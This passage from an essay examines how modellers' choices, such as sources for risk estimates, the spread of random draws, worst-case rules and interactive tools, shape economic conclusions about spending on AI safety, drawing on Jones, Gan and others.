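Taking inputs from outside evidence prevents a modeller from adjusting them until the answer looks right. This works well for the value of a statistical life, because economists can estimate it from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs, which has nothing to do with AI. It works less well for the risk from AI. The 75 and 40 percent in Gan's calibration come from the AI Futures Project, but they are that group's beliefs, and it offered them only as an example.

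A modeller who can choose the source can still largely choose the number. The researchers' median of 5 percent, their mean of 16 percent and the Harvard audience's 50 percent all come from surveys with similar wording. Modellers could name their sources, and say why they trust them, before solving the model, just as Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before running their race experiment.

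In a break-even analysis, the modeller solves for the level of risk at which the best decision changes, so there is no need to assume a level of risk. Readers can compare the result with their own estimates. In Jones's model, for example, the planner should spend something on safety if the chance of extinction within ten years exceeds about 2.4 percent, counting all ten years of sacrifice.

A cut-off works best when it is far from anyone's estimate of the risk. If it were one in a million, people who disagree about AI could still agree to spend. At 2.4 percent, it has estimates on both sides, since a median of 5 percent over a century is too low to reach it and the AI Futures Project's figures are far above it. The cut-off also depends on the other inputs. Halving the value of a life would double it to 4.8 percent, so readers who supply only their own view of the risk still accept the modeller's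 view of the other inputs.

### How a wide range can decide the answer

Jones's simulation draws inputs at random from wide ranges, but it is not fully neutral because the modeller must still decide how to spread the draws within each range. Suppose the risk could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 10 percent, with Jones's other inputs at their baseline values. Under the approximate form of his original condition, the planner spends nothing if the risk is below about 0.33 percent, so the spread of the draws affects how often the planner spends nothing.

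If every percentage point is equally likely, the share of draws below that cut-off is

(0.33 − 0.01)/(10 − 0.01),

or about 3 percent. But a modeller who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might make every tenfold step equally likely, so that the risk has the same chance of lying between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent. This is a uniform draw in logarithms, and the share becomes

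ln(0.33/0.01)/ln(10/0.01),

or about half. Two modellers who agree on the range and on every equation could thus report that safety spending is almost always worthwhile, or that it is worthwhile about as often as not.

Both ways of drawing the risk still depend on the modeller's beliefs. The even draw puts 90 percent of the weight on risks above 1 percent, while the logarithmic draw puts two thirds of it on risks below 1 percent. Jones draws the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent, so only one draw in 200 falls below 0.01 percent, where Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom.

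The share of draws with no spending can also mislead a planner who has to set a budget before learning the risk. In Jones's model, the expected loss is proportional to the risk, so if nothing else is uncertain, this planner needs only the average risk. That average is 5 percent for the even draw and 1.4 percent for the logarithmic one. Both are well above the 0.33 percent threshold for spending, so the planner should spend something in either case, even though the best choice in half of the logarithmic draws is to spend nothing.

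Correcting the units changes this, because the exact cut-off is then about 2.4 percent.

| | Every percentage point equally likely | Every tenfold step equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Draws below 0.33% | 3% | 51% |
| Average risk | 5% | 1.4% |
| Best budget at the average risk, with corrected units | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |

The difference in the last row is about $2.5 trillion a year for the United States, and it comes entirely from how the modeller spread the draws. Modellers who use wide ranges should therefore report results for more than one spread. Even ten million draws would only give a more precise result for the chosen spread.

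### General results and worst cases

Some results hold for whole families of formulas. For example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth reduces state risk however the hazard rate changes from one level of technology to the next, so the result doesn't depend on their picking a convenient curve. It still depends on their decision to describe technology with a single number. It also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which a legislature needs to set a budget.

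Worst-case rules remove the need for probabilities. Gan uses minimax regret, which lets a regulator choose how to divide compute without estimating how likely safety research is to work. The regulator must still list the possible cases, and a case that nobody takes seriously can decide the result.

In the earlier example of two rules for dividing compute, minimax regret selected rule A, which was at most 2 points worse than rule B, while B could be 6 points worse than A. If there were a third case, in which A leaves a 70 percent chance of catastrophe and B leaves 60 percent, A could be 10 points worse than B, while B would still be at most 6 points worse than A. A regulator using minimax regret would then switch to B, even if almost everyone thought the third case had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

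Leaving out a case is equivalent to giving it zero probability, and including it gives it as much influence as any other. The modeller's beliefs about probability therefore still affect the result through the choice of cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply worst-case reasoning more narrowly. Their speed limit is designed for the worst case only in what the firm knows and wants, and it is based on the regulator's best estimate of the danger.

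### Handing the model to other people

Modellers can also let users enter their own beliefs. *GATE* has an interactive tool where users can change inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding capacity and the computing power needed for full automation. Anthropic's scenario explorer also lets users set the parameters. These tools make it easy to see which inputs matter, and the modeller doesn't have to defend a single forecast.

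Adjustable settings do not let users change what the modeller left out. No setting in *GATE*'s modules can show how extinction risk would change the best level of investment. Many people will also keep the preset values, which then have as much influence as a published forecast would. Others may adjust the settings until they like the result, replacing the modeller's bias with their own. Showing which settings lead to each conclusion would be more informative than any single run.

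Comparing rival models can reveal beliefs that neither modeller noticed. For example, the planner in Jones's model and the planner in Growiec and Prettner's accept different extinction risks because the models differ on the level of consumption at which life becomes worth living. Neither paper presents that level as a belief about AI. Climate economists have made comparisons like this for decades by giving several models the same inputs.

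Agreement between models is less informative when they share assumptions. Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and Growiec and Prettner all use closely related utility functions, so they could be wrong in the same way about how much people value wealth. Gan's models of a single laboratory and of a race start from the same 75 percent scenario, so similar policy recommendations from the two would be closer to one piece of evidence than two.

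Critics with different beliefs have the strongest motive to look for mistakes. A blogger's criticism helped bring about the correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's report. Lashkari and Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper, questioned its survey evidence and its comparison with Covid-19 but did not reject its case for spending more. A modeller could go further and let a sceptic choose the inputs for one published set of results.

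Critics are more likely to find errors than to settle disagreements about the risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger spent weeks examining each other's arguments. Afterwards, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.
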